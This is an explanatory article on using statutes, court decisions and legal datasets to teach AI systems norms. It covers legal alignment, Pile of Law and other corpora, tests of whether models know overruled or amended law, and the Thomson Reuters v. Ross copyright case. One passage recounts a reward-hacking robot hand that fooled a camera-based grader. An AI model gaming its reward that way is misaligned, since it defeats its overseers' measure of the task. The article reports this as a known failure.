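# Teaching AI systems social norms from statutes and court decisions

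## What it means to learn norms from legal text

Legal scholars and AI researchers have proposed using statutes and court decisions to teach AI systems the standards of conduct recorded in them. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues and which companies then adapt to answer questions and carry out tasks. A norm here is a shared standard of what people ought or ought not to do. Some norms are informal, like the one against reading a stranger's letter over their shoulder. Others are codified, meaning someone with authority has written them into law. Legal text sets out the codified norms publicly and in detail, and much of it also records arguments about them.

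### Statutes, regulations and decisions

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Statutes tend to be general, and legislatures often leave the detail to a government agency, which then issues regulations. These rules have the force of law because a statute gives the agency power to make them. A court decision settles one dispute. In the published version, the judge usually recounts the facts, discusses each side's arguments and gives reasons for the outcome. The holding is the court's ruling on the point of law it had to settle to reach that outcome, and doesn't include other remarks the judge makes along the way. A decision is a precedent when later courts treat it as authority for cases with similar facts or legal questions. Case law is the whole body of published decisions, including the reasons given in them.

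The legal weight of a court decision depends on the country. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, past decisions bind later courts, and whole areas of law consist mainly of rulings. In civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, a written code is the main source of law, and judges in principle apply it without adding to it. A legal corpus, a large collection of legal text prepared for use as data, would therefore miss much of American law if it included only statutes, while a corpus of only the French codes would come closer to covering French law.

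### The hospital clerk

An invented but ordinary case shows how one norm takes several written forms. A patient's employer calls an American hospital to ask why the patient is off work. The patient has signed nothing allowing the hospital to answer, but a clerk looks up the record and tells the employer the diagnosis.

The norm against this appears in the Privacy Rule, a regulation that most Americans know by the name of its parent statute, HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first published the rule in December 2000. Under *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online version of federal regulations, a covered entity, such as a hospital or health insurer, "may not use or disclose protected health information without an authorization"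 that meets certain conditions, unless another provision permits or requires the disclosure. The conditions take up far more room than the prohibition. According to the printed edition of the clause, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020), the patient must sign and date a plain-language document that describes the information, identifies who may release it and who may receive it, gives the purpose, and sets an expiry date or event.

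HHS's *Employers and Health Information in the Workplace*, a guidance page for patients, covers almost exactly the clerk's situation. A provider whom an employer approaches directly cannot hand over the information without the patient's authorisation, unless other laws require it. But if the employer has asked the hospital to examine staff as part of workplace health monitoring, and needs the result to comply with safety law, the hospital may pass on what the employer needs, provided, as HHS explains, that it notifies the patient in writing. The clerk may also normally tell a sister who manages the patient's medicines what she needs to know for that purpose, once the patient has had a chance to object. Unless the patient has objected, the clerk may tell anyone who asks for the patient by name, including the employer, where in the building the patient is and how the patient is doing in general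 terms, for example that the patient is on the third floor and stable.

Now suppose that the employer dismisses the patient, who sues the hospital. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so the claim would rest on state law, probably on a tort (a civil wrong for which courts impose liability) such as breach of confidence. Unlike the clause, the court's decision would set out the details of one case, such as who called whom, what the clerk had learned in training, whether a form the patient signed on admission covered employers, and why the hospital thinks it should not be liable for a clerk who acted alone. The judge would address each point and reach a holding, perhaps that a hospital is liable when its staff reveal a diagnosis to an employer without the patient's consent. If a clerk in a later case revealed only that a patient was on the oncology ward, the court would have to decide whether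 the two cases are alike. A decision therefore includes reasons for the norm and a boundary that later judges can move. It also includes pages on filing deadlines and the admissibility of evidence, which have no bearing on medical confidentiality.

Most people would probably reach the same verdict, but for different reasons. Few would mention an authorisation form. They would talk about trust, about a patient who might lose a job over an illness, and quite possibly about the employer, who had no business asking. The Privacy Rule doesn't address that last complaint, because it generally applies to the provider's disclosures, not the employer's questions.

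### How legal text reaches a model

Developers can use a text like the HIPAA clause to shape a model at several points. In pretraining, a model's first and longest training, the developer feeds it a very large amount of text and adjusts its numerical settings so that it gets better at predicting the next word. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that pretraining datasets already contain extensive collections of case law, legislation, patents and legal treatises. The model learns to continue a regulation in the style of a regulation, just as it learns to continue gossip in the style of gossip, but nothing in pretraining marks the Privacy Rule as something to obey. Domain pretraining is pretraining, or a further round of it, on text from a single field, such as law.

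Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The set might contain several thousand short scenarios like the clerk's, each with a verdict, or answers that human raters or other models have scored. Here the developer does express a preference, and the model's behaviour shifts towards it.

With written guidance at the time of use, the developer gives the model text to work from without changing its settings. The text may be a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) or a statute that a search tool has just fetched. AI companies also write longer documents of principles, called constitutions or model specifications, and mostly use them during fine-tuning to score answers. Such a constitution is a company document with no legal force, though it may borrow from legal sources. The first one that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models drew on the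 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

The choice among these routes affects how easily a norm can be updated. If HHS amends the Privacy Rule, as it did in 2002 and 2013, a hospital can replace the clause in a system prompt the same afternoon. A model that learned the old wording in pretraining keeps it until someone retrains or corrects the model, which costs much more.

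### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Some work on law and language models aims at competence in legal tasks, such as interpreting contracts, finding the relevant statute, and passing bar examinations. Researchers test this competence with exam questions and retrieval tasks, and Kolt and colleagues observe that most existing evaluations measure nothing else. Few examine whether a model follows the law during other tasks, for example by avoiding fraudulent claims when it writes an advertisement. Competence matters for conduct, since a system can hardly follow rules deliberately if it does not understand them. But a model could correctly answer an exam question about the hospital clerk and then, while running the hospital's switchboard, give the employer the diagnosis.

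A different aim is to clean training data. Text from the internet is full of names, addresses and abuse, and developers have to decide what to remove before pretraining. Courts have long made comparable decisions about their own records, and Stanford researchers who built Pile of Law, a 256-gigabyte legal dataset, proposed that a model could learn from how courts made them. The model would learn to sort text, for example by deciding which names to keep and which to remove. In *Pile of Law and Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar who works on AI systems that obey the law, found the first results encouraging but called them "a very weak form of legal rule-learning". The models had picked up statistical trends in legal documents. O'Keefe argued that a law-following system would need to analyse the legal consequences of its own actions, and that engineers would have to build that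 analysis into systems that act on their own.

The most ambitious aim is to shape a model's judgment and behavior in general. Kolt and colleagues, including O'Keefe, call this legal alignment, where alignment means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values and intentions. They distinguish it from AI regulation, which puts duties on the companies that build and use the systems. A legally aligned system would follow the rules that would apply to a human in its place, whether or not those rules legally bind it. Kolt and colleagues also propose that AI systems use lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear instructions, and that designers copy legal structures such as the duty of loyalty a trustee owes a beneficiary.

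Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the others. A filter that correctly hides asylum seekers' names shows that court records contain a learnable pattern. We would need a separate test to learn how the same model would respond to a phone call from a patient's employer.

### The case for law as a source

John Nay, then a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, made an early, full case for teaching AI systems norms from legal text in *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023), which first circulated in 2022. The article starts from a familiar failure in machine learning. Nobody can write down how good or bad every action would be in every situation, so developers train systems on a stand-in score, and the systems find ways to raise it that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball, as judged by a human watching through a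 camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping.

Nay argues that lawmakers face the same difficulty, since no legislature foresees every case to which its statute will apply. They combine rules with broad standards, such as a duty of care, and leave courts to apply both to unforeseen facts. Even simple rules need interpretation. Nay cites an experiment in which fifty-two programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits. When run on the same driving data, the programs issued markedly different numbers and types of citations. In Nay's view, statutes therefore show what a society values, while case law shows how to apply a general directive to a particular situation. In the clerk's case, the HIPAA clause is the directive, and the court's treatment of the admission form is an example of applying it.

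The obvious rival is moral philosophy, and Nay gives six reasons for preferring law to it:

- There is no single ethical theory precise enough to build on.
- Ethics has no agreed way of testing its theories and offers little data on their application.
- It lacks settled precedent.
- Even if developers agreed on a theory, they would have no means of bringing the public to accept it.
- There would be no recognised procedure for revising the theory as attitudes changed.
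- Companies fear liability, so they have a commercial motive to deploy systems that obey the law and a much weaker one to deploy systems that are merely virtuous.

These reasons are stronger on procedure than on content. A working democracy has recognised ways of making, challenging and amending its laws, and no ethical theory comes with an equivalent. The claim that law is the more settled body of guidance is weaker. Kolt and colleagues, who share Nay's general outlook, describe law as "often complicated, indeterminate, and contested". The commercial argument can also count against the approach, because a company that wants to minimise liability may be happy with a system that finds loopholes, a danger Nay acknowledges. Nay also expects law's revisions to keep AI systems in step with society, but a corpus stops at the date of its collection, so somebody has to keep adding the revisions.

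Nay acknowledges other limits. The article covers only US law. Public law contains more prohibitions than positive goals, so it gives little guidance on what an AI system should try to achieve. Law also reflects who held power when it was made, and legal data contain racial, gender and political biases. Nay would like to give more weight to laws that better express what citizens now believe, but leaves the method to future research.

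Kolt and colleagues compare law with a more immediate alternative, the specification that an AI company writes for its own model. They find that such documents lack public scrutiny and contain few worked examples. Citizens can, at least ideally, observe and influence how law is made, and officials must often give reasons that others can contest. Courts then apply the rules to disputes between people with something at stake, which adds detail where conflict has shown it is needed. Kolt and colleagues imagine a system that is instructed to "respect privacy" and whose user asks it to unmask anonymous social media accounts from publicly available information. The instruction does not settle whether the system should comply. The Privacy Rule, in its own narrow field, is more specific. It distinguishes telling a patient's employer from telling a sister, and disclosing a diagnosis from disclosing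 a floor number. The survey acknowledges that company documents have been getting longer and more detailed, which narrows the gap in detail but does not change who writes them.

Kolt and colleagues treat law as a lower bound, "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe and ethical AI. Law covers only a small part of what a community values. It can also demand too much. Courts excuse some breaches on grounds of necessity, and civil disobedience is sometimes admirable. Kolt and colleagues state categorically that a well-aligned system will not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide.

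That position is hard to reconcile with the idea of a floor. A system that must refuse some laws needs a standard from outside those laws to recognise them, but the paper warns that letting AI systems pick which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. It suggests international human rights as one possible standard, which is a reasonable candidate for the extreme cases. In the paper's harder example, a tax law that quietly burdens a group too weak to change it, human rights principles would leave much to the system's judgement.

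Law and public approval also differ in more ordinary cases. Suppose a workmate overhears the patient's diagnosis in the canteen and repeats it to the boss. The workmate is neither a hospital nor an insurer, so the Privacy Rule does not apply, yet many people would think as badly of the workmate as of the clerk. People can also accept what the law forbids. Kolt and colleagues mention the driver who breaks the speed limit in a medical emergency, with the tacit approval of the public and of lawmakers. Such informal norms leave few traces in legal text, so a model trained only on that text would learn the clerk's duties far better than the workmate's.

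## What large legal datasets contain

A model can learn the clerk's duties from legal text only if someone has collected the text, made it machine-readable and recorded where each document came from. The collection also determines what the model reads besides the Privacy Rule, and most of a large legal corpus is not rules.

### From courthouse to dataset

Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court records that supplies many legal datasets. About 200 of its programs check court websites and download new decisions. These downloads usually lack an official citation, as Palin (2026) explains in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*. About 20 states give a decision its own number on release. Elsewhere, lawyers cite a decision by its volume and page in a printed series called a reporter, so it has no official citation until that volume is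 published.

Older decisions exist mainly in those books, so someone has to scan them. According to Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project*, the law school's library digitised more than 40 million pages between 2013 and 2018, which yielded about 6.7 million decisions from 360 years of American law. Ziegler (2024), who led the work for almost eight years, dates the full, unrestricted release to 1 March 2024. Harvard's scans stop in 2018, so Free Law Project is now scanning the reporters printed since then. By April 2026 it had scanned over 200,000 pages and hoped to reach 2.5 million by the autumn.

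Scanned pages need a lot of cleaning. Free Law Project's software finds and removes the notes that publishers' editors add around each decision, because publishers sometimes claim copyright in them. Text recognition then turns the images into characters but makes mistakes. Teraflop AI's *Caselaw Access Project FAISS index* contains a version of Harvard's collection in which the company corrected these errors for model training. For CourtListener's data, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) lists further repairs, such as deleting boilerplate and runs of repeated characters.

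Developers also remove duplicates, partly because models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) compared five major pretraining projects and found that four used MinHash, which gives each page a compact fingerprint and discards pages whose fingerprints nearly match. This is riskier in law than elsewhere because a small edit can change a rule. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gives an example from Thailand's Bankruptcy Act, which used to protect good-faith buyers from "the two preceding sections". A 1999 amendment replaced those words with "Section 115", and buyers affected by section 114 lost their protection. A filter that drops near-matches could discard either version.

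Finally, each document needs a court and a date, which can be lost when one team repackages another's data. CLERC, a collection for testing legal search, holds 1.84 million decisions from Harvard's scans. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) describes how researchers who needed the decision dates had to match CLERC's documents to Harvard's volumes by identification number, which recovered the dates for all but about 3,800 documents.

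### What Pile of Law holds

Henderson and colleagues built Pile of Law from 35 sources. It contains about 10 million documents and 30 billion words of English. The shares below are based on the sizes they list for each source.

| Source | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US court opinions (CourtListener) | 79GB | 31% |
| US court filings (CourtListener) | 70GB | 27% |
| Contracts from the Atticus Project | 42GB | 16% |
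| US Board of Veterans' Appeals decisions | 18GB | 7% |
| Contracts from EDGAR, the US database of company filings | 14GB | 6% |
| US state codes | 9GB | 4% |
| US congressional hearings | 8GB | 3% |
| Code of Federal Regulations | 0.9GB | 0.3% |
| US Code (federal statutes) | 0.4GB | 0.1% |
| All other sources | 15GB | 6% |

American statutes and regulations together make up about 4% of Pile of Law. The Code of Federal Regulations, which includes the Privacy Rule, makes up a third of one percent. By volume, a model's training data from Pile of Law would include a great deal of case law and very little of the statutes that Nay relied on to show what a society values.

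It would also get a great deal of advocacy. The filings include briefs, in which each party argues its own side, as well as exhibits and interim rulings. Limits on download speed meant that the researchers went back only to 2018. The filings come from an archive of federal court records, although, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, people file the vast majority of American cases in state courts. (Many disputes leave no published decision at all, a separate problem.)

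Some of the smaller sources are also lopsided. In every veterans' appeal, a veteran asks for more benefits and the government defends the existing award. Most appeals concern how severe a disability is or whether military service caused it. Bills before Congress take up nearly five times as much space as the federal statutes in force, and most bills never become law. The dataset also includes letters by the American founders, the world's constitutions, and legal-advice threads from Reddit that contain no profanity and have at least one answer with more than eight net upvotes.

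The collection is heavily American, though it includes decisions from two Canadian appeal courts and the European Court of Human Rights, as well as European Union law. It leaves out BAILII, the main free archive of British and Irish judgments, which forbids others to store its pages. Henderson and colleagues trained a modest-sized model on the data, and in this first attempt it performed about as well as smaller models trained on narrower legal text.

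### Legal text in general-purpose training data

Developers now also train general-purpose models on open case law. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte dataset of public domain and openly licensed text. Its 30 sources include Harvard's scans of court decisions, 900,000 CourtListener cases from 479 courts, documents from the US Government Publishing Office, and federal agencies' regulatory papers. A Common Pile dataset card puts the case-law portion at 6.9 million documents and 78GB, roughly 1% of the total.

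Kandpal and colleagues used the collection to train two models, both called Comma, with seven billion parameters (adjustable numerical settings) each. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text. This is good evidence that developers can do without unlicensed data at that scale, but the comparison doesn't show how much the legal text contributed.

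KL3M, another open collection, has a higher proportion of official text. According to Kandpal and colleagues, it holds about three terabytes, and its makers excluded text under even some open licences, which left almost nothing except government documents. These come from US federal and state bodies, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) estimates that KL3M is at least ten times larger than Pile of Law. The Cambridge Law Corpus (Östling and colleagues, 2023) has more than 250,000 British court decisions, some from the sixteenth century.

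### What the text does not mark

A good part of a court decision sets out arguments that lost. In the hospital case, the judge would restate, perhaps over several paragraphs, the hospital's claim that it is not liable for a clerk who acted alone, and then reject it. A passage cut from the middle of that restatement would read like a statement of law. The printed reporters include headnotes, in which editors pick out a decision's points of law, but Free Law Project's software removes them.

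Judges on the same court also disagree. CourtListener's data includes majority opinions, dissents, and concurrences (opinions by judges who accept the result for other reasons), but normally only the majority's reasoning binds later courts. If a developer joins these opinions into one document and drops the labels, the training text will contain a ruling and a dissent that argues against it just as confidently, without a label showing which is binding.

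Statutes go out of date less visibly. A current code contains only current text, but old decisions still contain quotations from earlier versions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts against the statute book as it stood on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of them, and in 67.1% of those from the Thai Supreme Court, the court had cited at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. A statute can also stay in the code after it loses its force. Texas kept its ban on gay sex in the penal code for years after the US Supreme Court struck it down in 2003.

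The hardest legal status to recover is whether a later court has overruled a decision, meaning declared it no longer good authority. The old opinion cannot mention this because it predates the later ruling. Lawyers rely on citators, commercial services whose editors read new decisions and flag the older ones they affect, but these services also make errors. A later court may also treat a decision less drastically, by criticising it or by distinguishing it, which means finding the facts different enough that the decision does not apply.

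Free Law Project is building a free citator with language models. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes software that finds every reference to an older case, including short forms such as "the Miranda case", and gives a model the six sentences on either side, labeled as coming from the majority or a dissent. In a trial on about 1,000 Supreme Court records, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught more than 90% of the overrulings. Hicks wrote in November 2026 that the tool was not yet ready and that checking for overturned cases still required a commercial service.

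### Booth, Payne and next-word prediction

*Booth v. Maryland* (1987) concerned a murder trial in which the jury, before choosing between death and prison, heard a statement about how the killings had affected the victims' family. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment forbids such statements in death-penalty cases. The majority thought a family's grief had little to do with the killer's blameworthiness. In 1989, *South Carolina v. Gathers* extended the rule to prosecutors' remarks about a victim's character.

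*Payne v. Tennessee* overruled both in 1991. A grandmother had told the jury that a small boy who survived the attack still cried for his mother. The Court, now divided six to three, held that states may let juries hear this kind of evidence.

A corpus that includes American case law will contain all three decisions. Pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next word, so a sentence in *Booth* counts as much as a sentence of the same length in *Payne*. The model learns from *Booth* to continue a discussion of family grief towards excluding the evidence, and from *Payne* towards admitting it. The dissents make this contrast less clear, because the *Booth* dissenters made many of the arguments that *Payne* later adopted, and the *Payne* dissenters defended *Booth*. Each view therefore appears in both a majority opinion and a dissent.

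The model can still learn the right answer from other documents. Courts have cited *Payne* as the governing rule for more than thirty years, often adding that it overruled *Booth*, so a model asked about current law will probably cite *Payne*. Obscure and recent cases lack these later citations. For forty years American judges followed *Chevron* (1984), under which they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024. Harvard's scans end in 2018 and Pile of Law dates from 2022, so *Chevron* is still settled law in both.

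Labelling *Booth* "overruled" would help but would be slightly wrong, because *Payne* left in place *Booth*'s ban on a victim's relatives telling the jury what they think of the defendant or what sentence they want. Oklahoma's highest criminal court treated that ban as overruled too, and the Supreme Court corrected the error in *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016).

How much this matters depends on the aim. A system that has to comply with the law needs to know that a prosecutor may now call the grandmother to testify. A model meant to learn how people reason about punishment and grief may learn more from the two opinions together than from *Payne* alone. Similarly, Henderson and colleagues kept older decisions that rest on racial discrimination, arguing that a legal model has to understand the civil-rights rulings that ended discriminatory legal regimes.

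### Whether models know which law is in force

*Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on 2,000 examples do very well at recognising an overruling when a single sentence announces it. Finding overrulings in whole opinions is harder. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models from that year the full text of Supreme Court decisions that had overruled earlier ones, and asked which cases had been overruled. The test covered 236 pairs of cases, and the median decision ran to about 17,600 words. Although the answer was in the text each time, Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case correctly only 73% of the time and GPT-5 only 71%. For example, *Payne* overruled both *Booth* and *Gathers*, but one model named *Gathers* and missed *Booth*. GPT-5 scored 82% on overrulings since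 1954 and 35% on those before 1882, although the early group had only 17 pairs.

Subtler treatments are even harder to classify. Demir and Canbaz (*Validate Your Authority*, 2026) asked models to identify how later courts had treated 239 cited decisions. The best score was 79% with five broad categories and 68% with the finer labels that citators use. The sample was small, and in more than half the cases the later court had merely distinguished the earlier decision.

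Researchers working with statutes have mostly tested how models handle changes in the law. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German provisions amended after the models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to a notice of termination by email in February 2025. Such objections required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since then. Without any documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions, which is worse than chance on those with only two possible answers, and its reasoning never earned full marks. It reached the right outcome on 83% when the system retrieved the version of the statute valid on the date in question.

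*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite mistake. China replaced several older statutes with a Civil Code in 2021, but the old statutes still generally govern events before then. The researchers took judgments issued from 2022 to 2024, removed the courts' reasoning and asked nine models which provisions applied. They scored the overlap between the provisions a model chose and those the court had cited, counting a match only if the version was also right. Every model scored above 70% where the Civil Code governed and below 25% where the old law did.

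Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this result, because the same models identified which version a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time, and most could answer abstract questions about when new law applies to past events. A simple hint about timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from around 14% to around 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below about 16% even with hints.

The German and Chinese results fit together if models favour whichever version of a law dominates their training text. Such a model would apply the old rule when an amendment is too recent to be in its training data, and the new rule, even to old facts, when the amendment came years earlier and most of the text reflects it. The evidence for the second error is less consistent outside China. Prior and colleagues compared questions set before and after late 2014 and found that models did significantly better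 on the recent ones only when they searched the web, which tends to return current statutes.

Giving models the relevant legal text helps to a degree. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU law repeals, corrects or extends another. The models answered 44% to 71% correctly from memory and 68% to 98% correctly when given the two documents. When the researchers altered the documents to mislead, for example by changing an effective date, scores fell to between 13% and 32%. The models were allowed to disregard text that looked wrong but rarely did.

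Giving a model the wrong version of a real statute harms its answers less than giving it a doctored one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the provisions a Thai court had cited, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now, and had other models grade the answers out of ten on the Thai bar examiners' scale. Using the current text lowered scores by 0.25 points where the legislature had amended the provision and by 0.79 where it had repealed it. For amended provisions, scores fell only where the rule itself had changed, not just its wording.

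Most published scores for legal AI do not reflect whether a model used the right version of the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions, and none graded this.

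## Who may copy the law: copyright and access

Editors at the large legal publishers, who write headnotes and run citators, already do many of the tasks that language models did badly in those tests. Open datasets leave out the headnotes and citators mainly because the publishers own them. Nobody owns the court decisions themselves, at least in the United States, but a developer may still have to pay for them or ask permission to download them in bulk.

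### Why American law has no owner

Copyright lets the author of an original text control its copying for decades. American courts have long refused to treat judges as authors. In *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), a dispute between two men who had published the Supreme Court's decisions, the justices agreed that neither could own the opinions. In *Banks v. Manchester* (1888), the Court applied the rule to state judges and to the summaries that judges write themselves. It reasoned that the public pays judges' salaries and that everyone bound by the law must be free to read it. The same principle covers statutes. Congress has also excluded from copyright whatever federal officials write as part of their jobs, so anyone may copy the Privacy Rule.

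Texts that explain the law are harder to classify. In Georgia's official code, annotations under each section summarise court decisions and the state attorney general's opinions. A state commission made up mostly of legislators hired the publisher LexisNexis to write them, under a contract that made the state their legal author. Georgians could read the statutes without annotations online for free, but the annotated set cost about $400. Carl Malamud, who runs the non-profit Public.Resource.Org, bought the volumes, scanned them and put them online, and Georgia sued.

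The US Supreme Court ruled against Georgia, five to four, in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that copyright law does not treat officials with the power to make law as authors of anything they produce in that role, even if the text has no legal force. Georgia's Code Revision Commission was in effect part of the legislature, so its annotations to the state code were free to copy.

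Roberts also noted that someone who read only the statutes would find a Georgia law against broad categories of consensual sex, with no hint that the state's supreme court had held important parts of it unconstitutional. That information is in the annotations, so a model trained only on the unannotated code would miss it too.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that more than twenty other states and territories had similar arrangements and might now struggle to pay for annotations. Justice Ginsburg argued that the commission was commenting on laws already passed, which is not part of a legislator's job. Even under the majority's rule, LexisNexis would own the annotations if it had written them on its own account, as publishers own the notes in many other annotated codes.

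### Private standards that become law

Legislatures and agencies often adopt a technical document by naming it, without reprinting the text. Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, must comply with the 2012 edition of the Life Safety Code, which covers matters such as fire exits. The Code of Federal Regulations names that document, but a private body, the National Fire Protection Association, wrote and sells it. A corpus built from the federal regulations therefore includes the duty to comply but omits most of what a hospital must do to comply.

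American courts have disagreed about why people may copy standards that have become law. In *Veeck* (2002), a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that once a town enacts a model building code, copyright does not protect the code as law. Later courts have mostly relied on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was copied, and the effect on the original's market. In 2023, an appeals court in Washington relied on fair use in ruling for Public.Resource.Org, which had posted hundreds of standards for free.

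In *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes*, decided in April 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, extended fair use protection to a business that publishes building codes online. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the trial judge had declined to stop the company while the case continued, because it would probably win on fair use. The company's purpose was public access to the law, it had copied whole standards because the law had adopted them whole, and the evidence of harm to sales was inconclusive. The Third Circuit affirmed. This early ruling settles less than a final judgment would, and fair use depends on who is copying and why, so a company that put the same standards into a training set would have to make its own case.

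In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ordered the European Commission to disclose four safety standards, mostly for toys, because it found that such standards form part of EU law. The court did not decide whether copyright protects the standards.

### How Ross built its training data

Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns, is one of the two main research services for American lawyers. It combines opinions that anyone may copy with headnotes that its editors write. A lawsuit over those headnotes led to the first ruling by a US appeals court on whether someone may train an AI system on copyrighted text without permission.

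Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounted how the dispute began in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto entered an IBM competition with an idea for a legal search tool that lawyers could question in plain English. They founded Ross Intelligence to build it. Ross had about ten million uncopyrighted opinions for the tool to search, but the tool also had to learn what makes a passage a good answer to a question. Ross asked Thomson Reuters to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

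Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase Solutions. Each memo contained one legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. LegalEase's lawyers and a subcontractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The passage they marked "great" was most often the one that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote.

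The memos used to train Ross's system are under seal, so Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, made up an example. In it, a headnote states that originality, in copyright, means independent creation and a minimal degree of creativity, and the matching question asks, in the same words, whether it does. Ross's system was therefore learning from the editors' wording of a point of law and from their choice of which sentences in a long opinion supported it.

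Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. Ross closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the case, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). A copyright claim can evidently put a small company out of business years before any court decides whether the claim is valid.

### The 2025 ruling

Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, first thought a jury should decide most of the dispute. In 2023 he believed that a headnote's originality depended on how much its wording overlapped with the opinion's. In February 2025 he said he had been wrong.

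In the new opinion, Bibas compared an editor to a sculptor. Nobody holds a copyright in a block of marble, but a sculptor who chooses what to cut away holds one in the statue. Likewise, Bibas held, a headnote can be original even if every word in it comes from the judge, because the editor chose which words to keep. Ross invoked the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Bibas rejected this argument, reasoning that there are many ways to state a point of law.

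Thomson Reuters accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes. Bibas ruled on one batch of 2,830, for which Ross's own expert had reported that the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes and differed from the opinions. He went through them one by one and found that no reasonable jury could doubt the copying of 2,243. He left the others for trial.

Ross's best fair use argument was that its customers never saw a headnote. Ross had turned the headnotes into numerical data for training, and the finished tool returned only passages from public judicial opinions. Courts had allowed such intermediate copying in several software cases, including one where a company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. Bibas distinguished these cases because the copiers had no other way to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect. Ross could have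 written its own questions from the opinions, or paid LegalEase to do so.

Bibas found that the nature of the work favoured Ross, since headnotes are not very creative, as did the amount taken, since none of the headnotes reached the public. He gave more weight to the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, which both favoured Thomson Reuters. Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and the copying could also harm a potential market in training data for legal AI. On the public's interest in reading the law, he answered that the opinions are already free and that "the public has no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law."

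### The appeal

Ross told the Third Circuit that its work had advanced science and widened access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ*. Several legal-research companies supported Ross. The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025) argued that individual headnotes lack originality and that the merger doctrine rules out copyright in them. Free Law Project (2025), which also joined a brief on Ross's side, warned that limits on the use of legal information restrict access to knowledge that should be open. Thomson Reuters answered that Ross could have built its product from the opinions it already had, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026).

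*UpCodes* came out while the appeal was pending. On 27 April, the judges in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) ordered both sides to explain what it meant for their case. Ross's lawyer opened the June hearing by arguing that *UpCodes* required the judges to reverse, according to the transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026). But one important difference between the disputes is that a builder needs the exact words of an adopted standard because those words are the law, whereas a headnote has no legal force and the opinion it describes is free.

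The court ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Editors had to decide which point each headnote would cover and how much of the facts and reasoning to include, and those choices were enough to make the headnotes original. The opinion quotes Westlaw's guidelines, under which editors generally follow the language of the decision they are summarizing but must make each note intelligible to someone who hasn't read that decision.

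Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains the fair-use reasoning in detail. The judges accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use, then looked at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a service that does the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". On the software cases, the court agreed with Bibas and said that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

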